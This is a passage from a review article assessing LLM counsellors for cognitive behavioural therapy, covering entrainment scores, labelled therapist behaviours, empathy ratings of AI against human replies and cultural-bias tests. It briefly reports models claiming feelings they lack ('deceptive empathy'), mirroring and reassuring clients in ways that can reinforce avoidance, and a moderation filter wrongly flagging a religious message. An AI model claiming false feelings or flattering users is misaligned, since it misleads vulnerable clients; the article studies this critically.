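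The USC students' results suggest that people can benefit from CBT exercises without any entrainment, though the evidence is weak, with only 38 students in three groups. *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the larger experiment that their exercises were part of. Over the 15 days, distress fell significantly among students who used the robot and among those who filled in ordinary worksheets, which involve no entrainment, but not among those who used the chatbot. The robot and the chatbot ran on the same model with the same prompts, so wording alone is unlikely to explain the difference between them.

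### When models entrain more than people

A counsellor can get an excellent entrainment score by repeating the client's words. If Ruth, the dental receptionist, types "I eat lunch in my car" and the counsellor replies "You eat lunch in your car?", the distance between the two messages is close to zero. One such reflection is fine, but Ruth would learn nothing from ten of them.

*Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer open models and found the reverse of the USC result. On its version of the distance score, where lower means more entrained, human role-plays of CBT scored 0.275, Mistral-7B 0.226, Gemma 3 12B 0.202 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.179. All three models were most entrained when validating the client and reflecting the client's words back. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the therapists scored worse because they asked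 more Socratic questions, which have to introduce something the client has not said.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Sinha and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a simulated client, so both sides of each conversation were LLMs, and two LLMs may well write more alike than an LLM and a person do. They also compared whole sentences instead of words. Their calculation also includes the client's next message, so it partly measures how far the simulated client follows the model. Nasir and colleagues found that how far the client follows the therapist was unrelated to empathy.

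The studies differ on what counts as a good score. Kian and colleagues treat the therapists' average as a standard for an LLM counsellor to aim at. This makes sense as long as the LLM falls short of that average, but a model that surpasses it by agreeing and mirroring can be delivering worse CBT despite its better score.

Another measure tracks emotion over a session by looking up each word in a list that rates words by how pleasant and how intense they are. *Feel the Difference?* (2025) reports that real CBT conversations vary more in emotion than LLM-generated ones. In Sinha and colleagues' data, clients' language became more positive in both kinds of session, but its intensity fell steadily in the human role-plays and drifted upwards in the simulated ones. The human sessions lasted about 60 turns and the simulated ones ten, so the simulated clients may not have had time to calm down. These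 results also come from the client's words, so when a model plays the client, they depend on that model as much as on the counsellor.

### Labelling what the therapist does

Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, sorted therapists' messages into 13 types of behaviour, including reflections on emotions or strengths, open questions, problem-solving, and normalising, which covers validation and reassurance. These categories show whether a therapist is asking, advising or explaining, which entrainment scores do not. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old.

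Two of the researchers labelled 283 therapist messages by hand and agreed well. They then gave GPT models a definition and three examples of each behaviour, and had them label the rest. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the hand labels, the best method scored 58 and random guessing scored 14, so even the best method often mislabels individual messages. Averages over many messages can still be compared between human and LLM text if the classifier makes the same mistakes on both.

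Chiu and colleagues based their standard of quality on 259 sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people resolve mixed feelings about changing a habit. Earlier researchers had judged 155 of these sessions high quality and 104 low quality.

GPT-4 resembled the low-quality therapists most clearly in how often it offered solutions. The share of its messages that did so was 32 percentage points above the average for human therapists, compared with about five points above for the low-quality therapists. The share that asked about clients' experiences was 14 points below the average. When a client shared a negative emotion, GPT-4 was also much more likely than the average therapist to respond with a solution. But all four models reflected clients' emotions more than the average therapist did, as high-quality therapists do, and they reflected clients' needs and strengths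 even more than the high-quality therapists did.

Chiu and colleagues conclude that LLMs often behave more like low-quality therapists than high-quality ones, though their totals are more evenly split. They compared the frequency of each behaviour, its timing and its fit to what the client had just done. GPT-4 was closer to high-quality therapy in 34% of comparisons and to low-quality therapy in 32%, and the rest were unclear. For the larger Llama 2 model, the figures were 38% and 25%. Only GPT-3.5 resembled low-quality therapy more often than high-quality therapy.

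The standard is also questionable for CBT because planning a change is part of the therapy. Ruth's homework of joining her colleagues for lunch would count as planning, one of the two behaviours that Chiu and colleagues class as solutions. However, they found similar patterns in a second set of 212 transcripts that included CBT. In either method, their labels record what a therapist did and when, which is closer to adherence than to competence, since a clumsy reflection gets the same label as a perceptive one. They also did not test whether any behaviour helped clients.

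Labels are more useful than a single score for fixing a chatbot. When Chiu and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling GPT-4 to ask more about clients' experiences, the share of its messages that did so rose from 30% to 57%. The other three models responded inconsistently to such instructions.

### Comparing replies with a therapist's own

A more direct approach is to stop a session after a client's message, have a model write the next reply, and compare it with what the therapist said. Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, did this with 17 sessions role-played by licensed professionals. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four small open models, with and without passages from CBT tutorials. Adding the passages made little difference.

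Scores based on shared words and phrases were very low. The best result on BLEU, a machine translation measure that runs from 0 to 100, was 1.3. Every model scored between 83 and 86 on BERTScore, which compares meaning, but raw BERTScores tend to be high even for unrelated sentences, so these results are weaker evidence of similarity than they look.

Low overlap with one therapist's reply is weak evidence that a response is poor, because there are many good ways to answer a client. Suppose Ruth says that she ate in her car again. "What went through your mind just before lunch?" and "That sounds lonely" are both good replies. They have no words in common, so whichever one the therapist chose, the other would score close to zero. "What went through your mind during lunch with your colleagues?" overlaps heavily with the first reply, but it shows that the counsellor wasn't listening. Bedi and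 colleagues recognise that a relevant reply can differ from the therapist's. A fairer test would have several therapists answer the same message and measure how similar their replies are.

Even the best strategy for a reply is unsettled. Sinha and colleagues showed eight reviewers, several with training in psychology, replies that validated the client, asked a Socratic question or offered another perspective. The reviewers agreed on which was best at a rate barely above chance.

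Bedi and colleagues also used a logical inference classifier to judge whether each generated reply contradicted the therapist's, and defined consistency as the absence of contradiction. Every model scored above 90 out of 100, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that LLMs are limited in maintaining consistency. The scores for the worst contradictions varied more, from 17 to 42. But a vague reply such as "Tell me more" passes easily because it contradicts nothing, and an irrelevant reply could pass too. When a client had been talking about exams, Mistral 7B generated a question about what might make it difficult to talk to their father that week, perhaps because a tutorial passage had mentioned a father.

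Bedi and colleagues scored skills and empathy automatically. GPT-4o rated six CTRS items, each from 0 to 6, and EPITOME produced three empathy scores, each from 0 to 2.

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 7B | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.29 | 3.53 | 3.88 |
| Interpersonal Effectiveness | 3.76 | 3.76 | 4.35 |
| Guided Discovery | 3.06 | 3.88 | 3.41 |
| Emotional reactions | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
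| Explorations | 1.94 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| Interpretations | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The therapists scored highest on five of the six CTRS items. On Guided Discovery, two of the small models beat them, although human raters in other studies have repeatedly found LLMs weak at this skill. The empathy scores make this result more surprising, because Qwen 7B tied for the best score on Guided Discovery but had the lowest score for explorations, the questions that probe a client's feelings.

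The paper's finding of limited empathy depends mainly on interpretations, which show that the counsellor has understood what the client feels. GPT-4o-mini scored zero for interpretations, but its three empathy scores total 2.28, against 1.28 for the therapists. Bedi and colleagues discount its near-perfect score for explorations because the questions were excessive and formulaic, and they may be right. But the therapists scored only 0.19 out of 2 for interpretations. Either they rarely showed that they understood their clients, or a scheme built for online peer support fails to capture much of how therapists show it. In the conversation about exams, the therapist asked whether the client had been feeling anxious about the upcoming one, a question that also names the feeling.

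## Single written replies, where AI is often rated as more empathic

Most researchers who study single replies ask people to read and rate them, because word-overlap scores don't measure whether a client would find a reply kind. Readers, including clinicians, usually rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. How much more empathic they seem depends heavily on who wrote the human replies and how much time they had.

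The design of these studies comes from general medicine. *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 Ayers and colleagues had a chatbot answer 195 questions that physicians had already answered on Reddit. Health professionals who read both answers preferred the chatbot's 78.6% of the time. Researchers have since compared chatbots with therapists in the same way, but only two of the single-reply comparisons below concern CBT. The others use couple therapy, advice columns and everyday sympathy, so they are better evidence of what readers respond to than of how well a model does CBT.

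### Couple therapy: GPT-4 against thirteen therapists

Hatch and colleagues tried to make the human replies hard to beat. They recruited 13 experts, most of them clinical psychologists, and told them they were competing with ChatGPT. The experts had a month to each answer nine of 18 short vignettes about couples. They then voted on one another's replies, and only the winning reply to each vignette entered the comparison. GPT-4 also wrote several replies to each vignette, and the researchers picked the best. In the prompt, they defined the qualities on which readers would judge the replies and told GPT-4 to optimise them.

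In March 2024, 830 American adults read one reply to each vignette without knowing whether a therapist or GPT-4 had written it. They recognised the therapists' replies 56% of the time and GPT-4's 51%, only slightly better than chance. The share of readers who recognised GPT-4's reply varied by vignette, with 75% for one and 34% for another.

Readers also rated five statements on a seven-point scale, for example that the reply was caring and understanding, which gave a total between 5 and 35. GPT-4 scored modestly higher, averaging 27.7 against the therapists' 26.1. Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference and report a d of 1.63, which is hard to accept. The gap of 1.6 points is about a third of a point per statement. The average total was also 29.5 when readers believed a therapist had written the reply and 23.8 when they believed ChatGPT had. That difference alone implies a standard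 deviation of at least 2.8 points, so d in its usual sense cannot be much above 0.6.

### Two studies of CBT

*Comparing Human and AI Therapists in Behavioral Activation for Depression* (Napiwotzki, 2025) compared eight trainee psychotherapists in Hannover with six LLMs in April and May 2024: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini Pro 1.5, Claude Opus, Llama 3 70B and Command R+. The trainees and LLMs were given ten scenarios, each describing a patient's reaction, such as crying after failing at a difficult therapeutic task. For each scenario, they wrote what the patient was probably thinking and feeling, how they would continue the therapy, and what they would say. Two licensed psychotherapists scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them.

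The LLMs averaged 4.33 for empathy and the trainees 3.14. The LLM scored higher in about 46 of the 48 possible LLM-trainee pairs. The LLMs also scored higher on anticipating the patient's emotions (4.69 against 3.36). The trainees then attended a five-hour workshop and had five weeks to study the materials, which raised their empathy score to 3.64. The LLMs had the same materials in their prompts for the second test, and their score barely changed, at 4.35.

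The trainees worked under much worse conditions than the models. They had 90 minutes to answer 20 multiple-choice questions and write 30 open answers by hand, which left less than three minutes per open answer. Napiwotzki accepts that the pen-and-paper format may have shortened their answers and affected the ratings.

The raters also counted validation strategies. One of these, "radical genuineness", means sharing a personal reflection, such as "I would have felt the same", which an LLM can hardly do truthfully. The raters found it 14 times in the LLMs' first set of answers and eight times in the trainees'. Such a remark counts as good validation here, but Iftikhar and colleagues would call it deceptive empathy from an LLM.

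*Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, 2026) was fairer to the human writers. It covered internet-based CBT, in which patients work through an online programme and a therapist supports them through written messages and calls. Four psychologists, with a median of 12 years' clinical experience, answered invented messages from patients with functional somatic disorder, a condition of persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. They took a median of 18 minutes per reply. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, answered the same messages, and Lamm used its first reply to each. Fifty-four clinicians then rated both replies to each of five messages.

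| Rating (1 to 5) | Llama 3.1 70B | Psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| Helpfulness | 3.85 | 3.93 |
| Empathy | 4.31 | 4.08 |
| Professionalism | 4.25 | 4.11 |
| Adherence to the programme | 4.13 | 4.13 |

Llama's replies and the psychologists' replies clearly differ only in their empathy ratings, and Lamm considers even that gap too small to be meaningful. The difference is bigger in the clinicians' written comments, which describe Llama's replies as polished but generic and impersonal, at times too empathic, and not challenging enough. The clinicians found the psychologists' replies less tidy but more concrete and personal.

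Suppose Ruth, the dental receptionist, writes that she is too tired to join her colleagues for lunch on Thursday. The reply "It makes complete sense that you need to rest, so be gentle with yourself" would probably be rated as highly empathic, but it would also help her keep avoiding them by eating in her car. A reply that acknowledges her tiredness and asks whether she could manage ten minutes is less soothing but better CBT. Some of Lamm's clinicians also worried that the model's advice might reinforce avoidance.

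Only 30 of the 54 clinicians wrote comments, and people with a complaint may be more likely to comment, so the criticism may be overrepresented. The study also put the psychologists at a disadvantage, because they wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, while Llama wrote in English.

### What readers believe about the author

Hatch and colleagues' readers gave much higher ratings to replies they thought a therapist had written, whoever the actual author was. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger link between believed authorship and ratings among 43 licensed clinicians in Sweden. The clinicians compared GPT-4's answers to readers' letters with answers experts had published in a newspaper. They guessed the author correctly only 45% of the time. On a five-point scale for emotional empathy, they gave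 4.12 to answers they thought were an expert's and 2.42 to answers they thought were AI's.

These figures do not prove that the belief caused the rating. A clinician who finds an answer cold may conclude that a machine wrote it, as one of the Brown psychologists did. To test whether the belief affects the rating, researchers have to control what they tell readers about who wrote each answer.

PsyPost describes a three-phase study of 84 clinical psychology students, who had each completed three to six months of a clinical internship. The students rated excerpts from three real therapy sessions and three excerpts by a customised version of ChatGPT 4, using a five-point scale for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness. The researchers had matched the excerpts for length, topic and complexity.

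| Phase | What the students were told | Which text they rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about the source | The AI's |
| 2 | The reverse of the truth | The AI's, labelled as human |
| 3 | The truth | The human therapists' |

The order was the same for all three qualities. Phase 2 is weak evidence by itself, because the AI text had already won in phase 1 and now also had the more attractive label. The reversal in phase 3 is more informative, because the human text won with the same wording that had lost before. But by then the students had probably read the excerpts twice, and they had just learned that the researchers had misled them. They were also training for the job that the AI was imitating. PsyPost reports the direction of each shift but not its size.

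In 2025, Rubin and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment in which everyone read AI-written replies and only the label varied, at random (described in Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026, *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*). Readers rated replies with a human label as more empathic, but rated those replies lower the more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit them. So the label affects how empathic a text seems, and a therapist who polishes messages with an LLM may lose some of the benefit of being human if clients find out.

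Telling people who wrote a reply may raise their ratings of human replies more than it lowers their ratings of AI replies. Jain, Pareek and Carlbring (2024), in *Revealing the source*, had 140 people rate replies to mental health questions by ChatGPT and by human professionals, without naming the source. ChatGPT's replies scored higher for authenticity, professionalism and practicality. Six months later, 111 of the same people rated the replies again, knowing who had written them. Ratings of the human replies rose by about half a standard deviation, while ratings of ChatGPT's replies hardly changed. The study had no group that stayed uninformed, so some of the change could be due to the passage of time.

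### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

Clients normally know whether they are writing to a person or a machine, and many can choose. Wenger and colleagues gave 691 people this choice across four experiments. In the first three, participants imagined a situation, such as arriving to see their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and got a reply that really came from that source. The AI was ChatGPT-4o.

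Participants picked the human deck 57% to 62% of the time. Yet when they picked the AI, they rated its replies as more empathic and said the replies made them feel more heard. Wenger and colleagues call this the AI empathy choice paradox. However, about a quarter of participants in two of the experiments chose AI most of the time.

These participants rated the AI higher while knowing the source, but the psychology students in phase 3 did the opposite. One possible reason is who wrote the human replies. In the first two experiments, five undergraduates each had to write 40 sympathetic messages, whereas the psychology students read excerpts from real therapy. Another possible reason is that Wenger and colleagues' participants rated an AI reply only after choosing to receive one, so the ratings come from moments when they were open to it and exclude people who never chose the AI.

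The psychologist Anat Perry has argued that human empathy is valuable because it is demanding for the giver and so shows that the recipient matters. Participants did rate replies as more empathic when they seemed to have taken more effort, but they thought the AI had made more effort than the humans, so effort does not straightforwardly explain the paradox. It is unclear whether they literally meant that the AI had made an effort or were answering as if it were a person.

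The lack of a relationship with the AI may better explain why people prefer human empathy. In Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Daryl Cameron suggests that people may accept less skilful empathy from someone they know well. But participants in these experiments preferred humans even though they were strangers, so a general reluctance to rely on AI probably contributes. This reluctance extends to therapy. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports that 201 surveyed adults significantly preferred psychotherapy communication without any AI assistance.

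### Length, tone and time

GPT-4's replies in Hatch and colleagues' study were almost twice as long as the therapists', and a longer reply has more room for sympathy. To test whether this explained GPT-4's lead in empathy, the researchers had a language classifier score all 36 replies and adjusted the scores for length and for the number of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. The lead shrank from a d of 0.75 to 0.25. This is weak evidence that length explains the lead, because the 95% interval ran from −0.73 to 1.18, which includes leads larger than the original. The researchers adjusted the classifier's scores, and nobody has shown that readers' ratings would shrink in the same way.

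Matching the length in advance is a better test. The psychologists in Lamm's study and Llama 3.1 had the same target length, and their median replies were 1,587 and 1,674 characters, respectively. The model's replies were still rated slightly more empathic. In the blind phase of the three-phase study, readers also preferred the AI excerpts to human excerpts of similar length. Extra length may increase the AI's lead, but readers can prefer AI text even when the lengths are similar.

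GPT-4's replies to the couples were also more positive in tone. Warm wording is part of expressed empathy, so it would be wrong to subtract all of this difference as a distortion. Warmth is a problem when it would fit any client equally well. Researchers could measure this generic warmth by showing readers a reply the model wrote to someone else, much as Kian and colleagues shuffled replies between conversations. If the empathy ratings barely fell, readers would be rewarding tone rather than understanding.

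The size of AI's lead in empathy ratings seems to depend most on the human writers' circumstances. The table shows each lead as a percentage of the rating scale's full range, since some studies used five points per item and others seven.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Napiwotzki, first test | Trainees, by hand, under three minutes per answer | 30% |
| Napiwotzki, second test | The same trainees after a workshop | 18% |
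| Wenger and colleagues, second experiment | Undergraduates, 40 replies each | 14% |
| Franke Föyen and colleagues | Newspaper experts, median 834 words | 9% |
| Lamm | Psychologists, about 18 minutes per reply | 6% |
| Hatch and colleagues | Therapists with a month, best replies selected | 5% |
| Wenger and colleagues, fourth experiment | Members of the public, one reply each | 4% |
| Wenger and colleagues, third experiment | Highly rated members of the public and crisis responders | 3% |

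The figure for Hatch and colleagues covers all five of their statements, and the figure for Franke Föyen and colleagues averages three kinds of empathy. The models, readers and questions also differed, so the table cannot isolate the effect of time. But AI's lead is large only where the humans were hurried, inexperienced or writing in bulk, and it falls to a few per cent where they were not. Expertise may matter less than attention, since the members of the public in the fourth experiment had no special training but each answered one real person.

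The newspaper columns are an exception to the pattern because those experts wrote at length and for publication. However, the comparison uses six columns, four of them by the same person. Columnists also have to address all their readers, which may make their answers less personal than private replies.

Most of these ratings came from readers who were not the client. The best check on whether this matters is the fourth experiment by Wenger and colleagues, in which 148 participants described situations from their own lives and later received replies to them. They still rated the AI's replies as more empathic, so the AI's lead cannot be due only to ratings by outsiders.

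AI replies can still be rated higher when the human writers are more skilled. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, readers rated AI replies above those of trained crisis responders, and the third experiment used replies from the same collection. However, Wenger and colleagues found no reliable lead for the AI over the best human replies on authenticity or on feeling connected to the responder.

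### Why the lead may not carry over to a session

A vignette states the problem, so whoever replies knows from the first line, for example, that one partner is depressed and the other dismissive. In a session, the counsellor has to find out what the problem is, which GPT-4 failed to do with the panic-attack client in the Brown study.

Readers who see only one reply per client cannot tell whether the next ten replies would open with the same sympathetic formula, or what the reply leads to. A therapist may ask an uncomfortable question because it will help twenty minutes later, but in a single-reply test readers compare that question with reassurance that feels better immediately. This should particularly disadvantage guided discovery, which relies on such questions.

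*A quantitative comparison of AI and human therapists during simulated therapy* suggests that some of the preference for AI disappears over a whole session, at least among skilled raters. The study collected 103 simulated CBT sessions, in which 19 human therapists and 16 chatbots talked to clients played by AI. The chatbots used more words and a more positive tone, and matched the client's sentiment and meaning more closely, all of which seem to help AI in single replies. Skilled raters could still reliably detect the chatbots and disliked them, while unskilled raters could not reliably tell which sessions were AI.

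Expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because the licensed clinicians in the Swedish study preferred GPT-4's advice when they read one answer at a time. The length of the interaction probably matters too, which is why Iftikhar and colleagues compared whole sessions. They accept that LLMs outperform human counsellors at writing an isolated empathetic response, but say researchers know much less about how LLMs behave over a session.

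### The case that it is real skill

Despite these limits, the single-reply results are meaningful, because a session consists of replies and a counsellor who cannot write a good one will not conduct a good session. The tests also required more than a pleasant tone. Napiwotzki's LLMs had to state what a patient was probably feeling and why, which is a useful ability in a counsellor whether or not the model feels anything. The psychotherapists who scored the answers found the LLMs' more fitting than the trainees'.

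The human writers' lack of time is partly a flaw in the experiments, but it also reflects real services. Lamm capped the psychologists at 30 minutes per message to imitate the time pressure of routine internet-based CBT. An LLM can reply as carefully to the last patient of the day as to the first, which a tired therapist may not manage.

In internet-based CBT, answering messages is a large part of the therapist's work, so a test of single replies comes close to the real task. In this setting, Llama 3.1 70B matched experienced psychologists with a plain prompt, no additional training and without anyone choosing the best of several drafts. Much stronger models have come out since. Lamm proposes that the model write a draft for the therapist to edit. The therapist, who knows the patient, could then add the concrete suggestion or the challenge that the clinicians found missing. It is unclear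 whether this would save time, since one study Lamm cites found that AI drafts did not reduce the time spent per message in a medical setting.

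## Tests of cultural understanding

A reply can seem kind to most readers but still be wrong for the client because it is based on values the client does not hold. Few researchers have tested for this in AI-led CBT. Iftikhar and colleagues had practitioners review whole CBT sessions, and a South African team has built a CBT chatbot around local values. Most other tests of LLMs score a single reply to a message about health or feelings, and research on languages other than English is mainly about recognising depression rather than treating it.

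### What cultural adaptation adds to human therapy

If adapting therapy to a client's culture made no difference, an LLM counsellor that could not do it would lose little. Hall, Ibaraki and colleagues (2016), in *A Meta-Analysis of Cultural Adaptations of Psychological Interventions*, pooled 78 studies with almost 14,000 participants, 95% of whom were not European American. People who received an adapted intervention ended up better off than the comparison groups by a g of 0.67. (Like d, g expresses a difference in standard deviations.)

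In over a third of these studies the comparison group got no intervention at all, so part of the 0.67 is the benefit of therapy itself. A fairer comparison, between an adapted treatment and the same treatment without the adaptation, gave a g of 0.52. That would put the average client in the adapted treatment ahead of about 70% of clients in the unadapted one. But only 13% of the studies, or about ten, made this comparison, and Hall and colleagues saw signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. Smith, Soto and colleagues (2018), in *Cultural Adaptations and Therapist Multicultural Competence*, found an average effect of 0.50 across 99 studies, which fell to 0.35 once they allowed for unpublished studies.

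The evidence on CBT alone is weaker. Wakif, Ip and colleagues (2026) pooled 16 randomised trials in *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86 standard deviations, but the 95% interval ran from 0.07 to 1.66, or from almost no effect to a very large one. For depression, the estimate was 0.59 and the interval included zero, yet the paper's discussion lists depression among the strongest results. Results varied so much between trials that Wakif and colleagues treat the averages as descriptive summaries.

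Twelve of the 16 trials compared adapted CBT with usual care or a waiting list, so they mostly show that CBT can work in other cultures, not that adapting it helped. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, which discusses therapy for Asian American families, notes that only a few studies have found adapted CBT more effective than standard CBT. Wakif and colleagues excluded apps and web-based programmes, so their results don't cover software.

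Cultural adaptation probably helps, and an LLM counsellor that cannot adapt might be less effective by roughly a third to a half of a standard deviation. That range comes from many kinds of treatment, and the figure for CBT may be lower.

In a second analysis of 15 studies, Smith and colleagues found that clients' ratings of their therapist's cultural competence correlated .38 with outcome, while therapists' ratings of themselves correlated only .06. The client's view was also the best predictor of outcome in the findings on empathy.

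### How often human therapists miss culture

Human therapists do not set a high standard for cultural understanding. *Cultural humility and racial microaggressions in counseling* (2016) surveyed 2,212 clients from racial and ethnic minorities, and 81% reported at least one racial microaggression (a slight or dismissal connected with race) from a counsellor over their whole course of counselling. The most common types included denying or not noticing stereotypes and bias, and avoiding cultural issues.

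Kuo, Rudecindo and colleagues (2024) come closer to a rate per session, using reports from 1,997 clients of 72 therapists at a university counselling centre. According to Psychiatric News (2024), clients were asked at the start of each session whether any aspect of their cultural background, such as race, nationality, gender or religion, had come up in the previous one. They said yes for 48.4% of 10,731 sessions. The figure was 66.2% for clients who were Black, Indigenous or people of colour and 39.8% for White clients, and the size of this difference varied between therapists.

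The figures give a rough yardstick for LLM counsellors, although a session without such a conversation is not necessarily a bad one. Someone who came to talk about an exam may not want to discuss religion. Nobody seems to have collected the same reports from users of LLM counsellors.

Giving clients a counsellor of their own race does not prevent microaggressions. In the microaggression survey, the race of client and counsellor made little difference to how often these happened, and clients felt them more strongly when the counsellor shared their race. Clients who saw their counsellor as culturally humble reported fewer of them.

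### What practitioners saw in AI-led CBT sessions

Iftikhar and colleagues drew on 137 sessions, the 110 in which peer counsellors played the client and the 27 built from transcripts. They coded the objections of the peer counsellors and three licensed psychologists, reduced 41 codes to 15, and matched these to professional codes of conduct such as the American Psychological Association's. They call the results ethical violations and group them under five themes: lack of contextual adaptation, poor therapeutic collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and lack of safety and crisis management.

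Five of the 15 violations bear on culture, context or bias:

| Violation | Example |
|---|---|
| Rigid adherence to method | The model reduced a client's experience to textbook definitions and offered template advice |
| Dismissing lived experience | A client was sad at having hurt their mother, and the model talked about self-worth |
| Cultural bias | The model recast a conflict with family values as a matter of personal boundaries |
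| Religious bias | A message about a minority faith's ritual triggered a warning |
| Gender bias | The system flagged messages about female perpetrators but not a similar one about a man |

The client in the second row came from the Global South and had disobeyed some of the rules at home. Their mother had found out and was hurt, and seeing her hurt made the client sad. The LLM counsellor replied that a person's worth does not depend on what someone else does or says, even someone they loved and trusted. The client had a relationship to repair and perhaps rules to think over, but had said nothing about self-worth. A better reply would have asked what the rules meant to them.

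In the cultural bias example, a user said that looking after themselves conflicted with what their family valued, and the model gave advice about independence. A peer counsellor objected that the user was "clearly concerned about their role within their family". Hays warned human therapists about the same mistake with the Vietnamese client. The model made it even though the user had already told it about the family's values.

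The problems in the last two rows may have a different cause from the rest, because companies often run a separate filter on messages to and from a model. The user who wrote about a religious ritual felt ashamed of it, and the system treated the message as promoting extremism. Iftikhar and colleagues say that the gender bias could come from either the model or the platform's moderation. If it comes from a filter, changing the system prompt won't fix it. The gender example comes from one peer counsellor's account of trying both versions, not from a controlled test.

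The framework lists 15 violations but does not report how often each occurred, including cultural bias. The team did not code the human sessions for the same violations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Iftikhar and colleagues suspect that the cultural bias comes from training text full of Western values and that better prompts may not be enough to fix it. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training text or comparing prompts.

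Others had already made this complaint. In 2024, Aleem, Zahoor and Naseem tested ChatGPT as a therapist for a simulated Pakistani client. Iftikhar and colleagues cite them among researchers who had documented the limits of LLMs in mental health, including cultural limits. ChatGPT has changed so much since then that the test is now mainly of historical interest.

### Changing only the client's identity

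In an identity-swap test, researchers send the model the same message twice and change only who the client says they are. Comparing the two replies shows whether the model responds better to one client than to the other, which reviewers cannot tell from a single poor reply.

A test could use ten invented messages about stress at work, each in two versions. In one version the client doesn't mention culture, and in the other the client adds that their family is from Pakistan. A rater who sees only the replies would score each for expressed empathy from 0 to 6.

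| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No culture mentioned | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Pakistani family mentioned | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | −0.3 |

The mean difference is −0.3. Some messages draw warmer replies than others whoever sends them, and taking the difference within each pair removes that variation. The ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.67, which gives a standard error of 0.67 / √10 = 0.21 and a 95% interval from about −0.8 to +0.2. The result is therefore consistent with either a considerable bias or none. A researcher would need around 40 pairs for a good chance of detecting a true gap of 0.3.

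An LLM can also give different replies to the same message. Before attributing a difference in scores to the word "Pakistani", the researcher should send the unchanged messages twice and check how much the scores of the replies differ.

The test's main weakness is that it measures equal treatment rather than understanding, and adding more pairs would not fix this. A model that ignores culture altogether sends both clients the same reply and gets a perfect score of zero. Sending the same reply may itself fail the client who feels he should not move out while his family needs him. When the replies do differ, the average does not show whether the model adapted to the client or relied on a stereotype.

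### GPT-4 and inferred race

*Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024) is often cited for the finding that LLMs show less empathy to Black users, but its two tests gave different results. Both tested single replies to Reddit posts about mental health, using a 2023 version of GPT-4.

In the first test, a true identity swap, Gabriel and colleagues took 11 posts that gave no clue to the author's identity and added either an explicit statement ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or a hint, such as a mention of wearing one's natural hair. Classifiers scored the replies on EPITOME's three kinds of empathy, where 2 is the maximum. Averaging the published figures over all the versions gives 0.50 for GPT-4's replies to Black authors and 0.51 for its replies to White authors. Paid online workers who answered the same posts averaged 0.41 and 0.46. The researchers conclude that such cues affected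 GPT-4 less than they affected people, but with only 11 original posts they could have missed a small bias.

The main result comes from the second test, which used real posts for which GPT-4 had guessed the poster's race. It labelled 253 posts as by Black people, 58 as by Asian people and 47 as by White people, and could not assign a race to the other 520. Replies to posts labelled as by Black people scored between 2% and about 15% lower for empathy, depending on the prompt, and replies to those labelled as by Asian people scored 5% to 17% lower.

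People wrote these posts about different problems in different words, and some problems draw more open sympathy than others. Human replies on Reddit to the posts attributed to Black authors also scored about 11% lower than replies to posts attributed to White authors. Either GPT-4 and the Reddit users had a similar bias, or something in the posts lowered both sets of scores. The swap test supports the second explanation for GPT-4, but it cannot rule out a bias triggered by dialect or subject matter, which a single added phrase does not capture.

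When Gabriel and colleagues told GPT-4 to take race, gender and age into account, the significant differences between groups disappeared. The same instruction had mixed results with GPT-3.5 and with a Llama model trained on mental health data.

### Later swap tests

Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, combined culture, age and gender into 315 identities and attached them to 300 real accounts of emotional experiences. They tested Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When an identity specified only culture, all four models expressed less empathy towards people from a "Confucian" culture than towards any other group.

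This isn't obviously bad, since a more restrained reply might suit some of those clients. The scoring scheme is again EPITOME, which was built on English-language peer support and rewards open warmth. Hardly any client would use the label, either, since people say they are Korean or that their parents came from Taiwan. Culture also had little effect on the quality of Llama 3's replies. Adding a culture alone changed the score by less than 0.1 points, while some gender labels changed it by up to 0.6.

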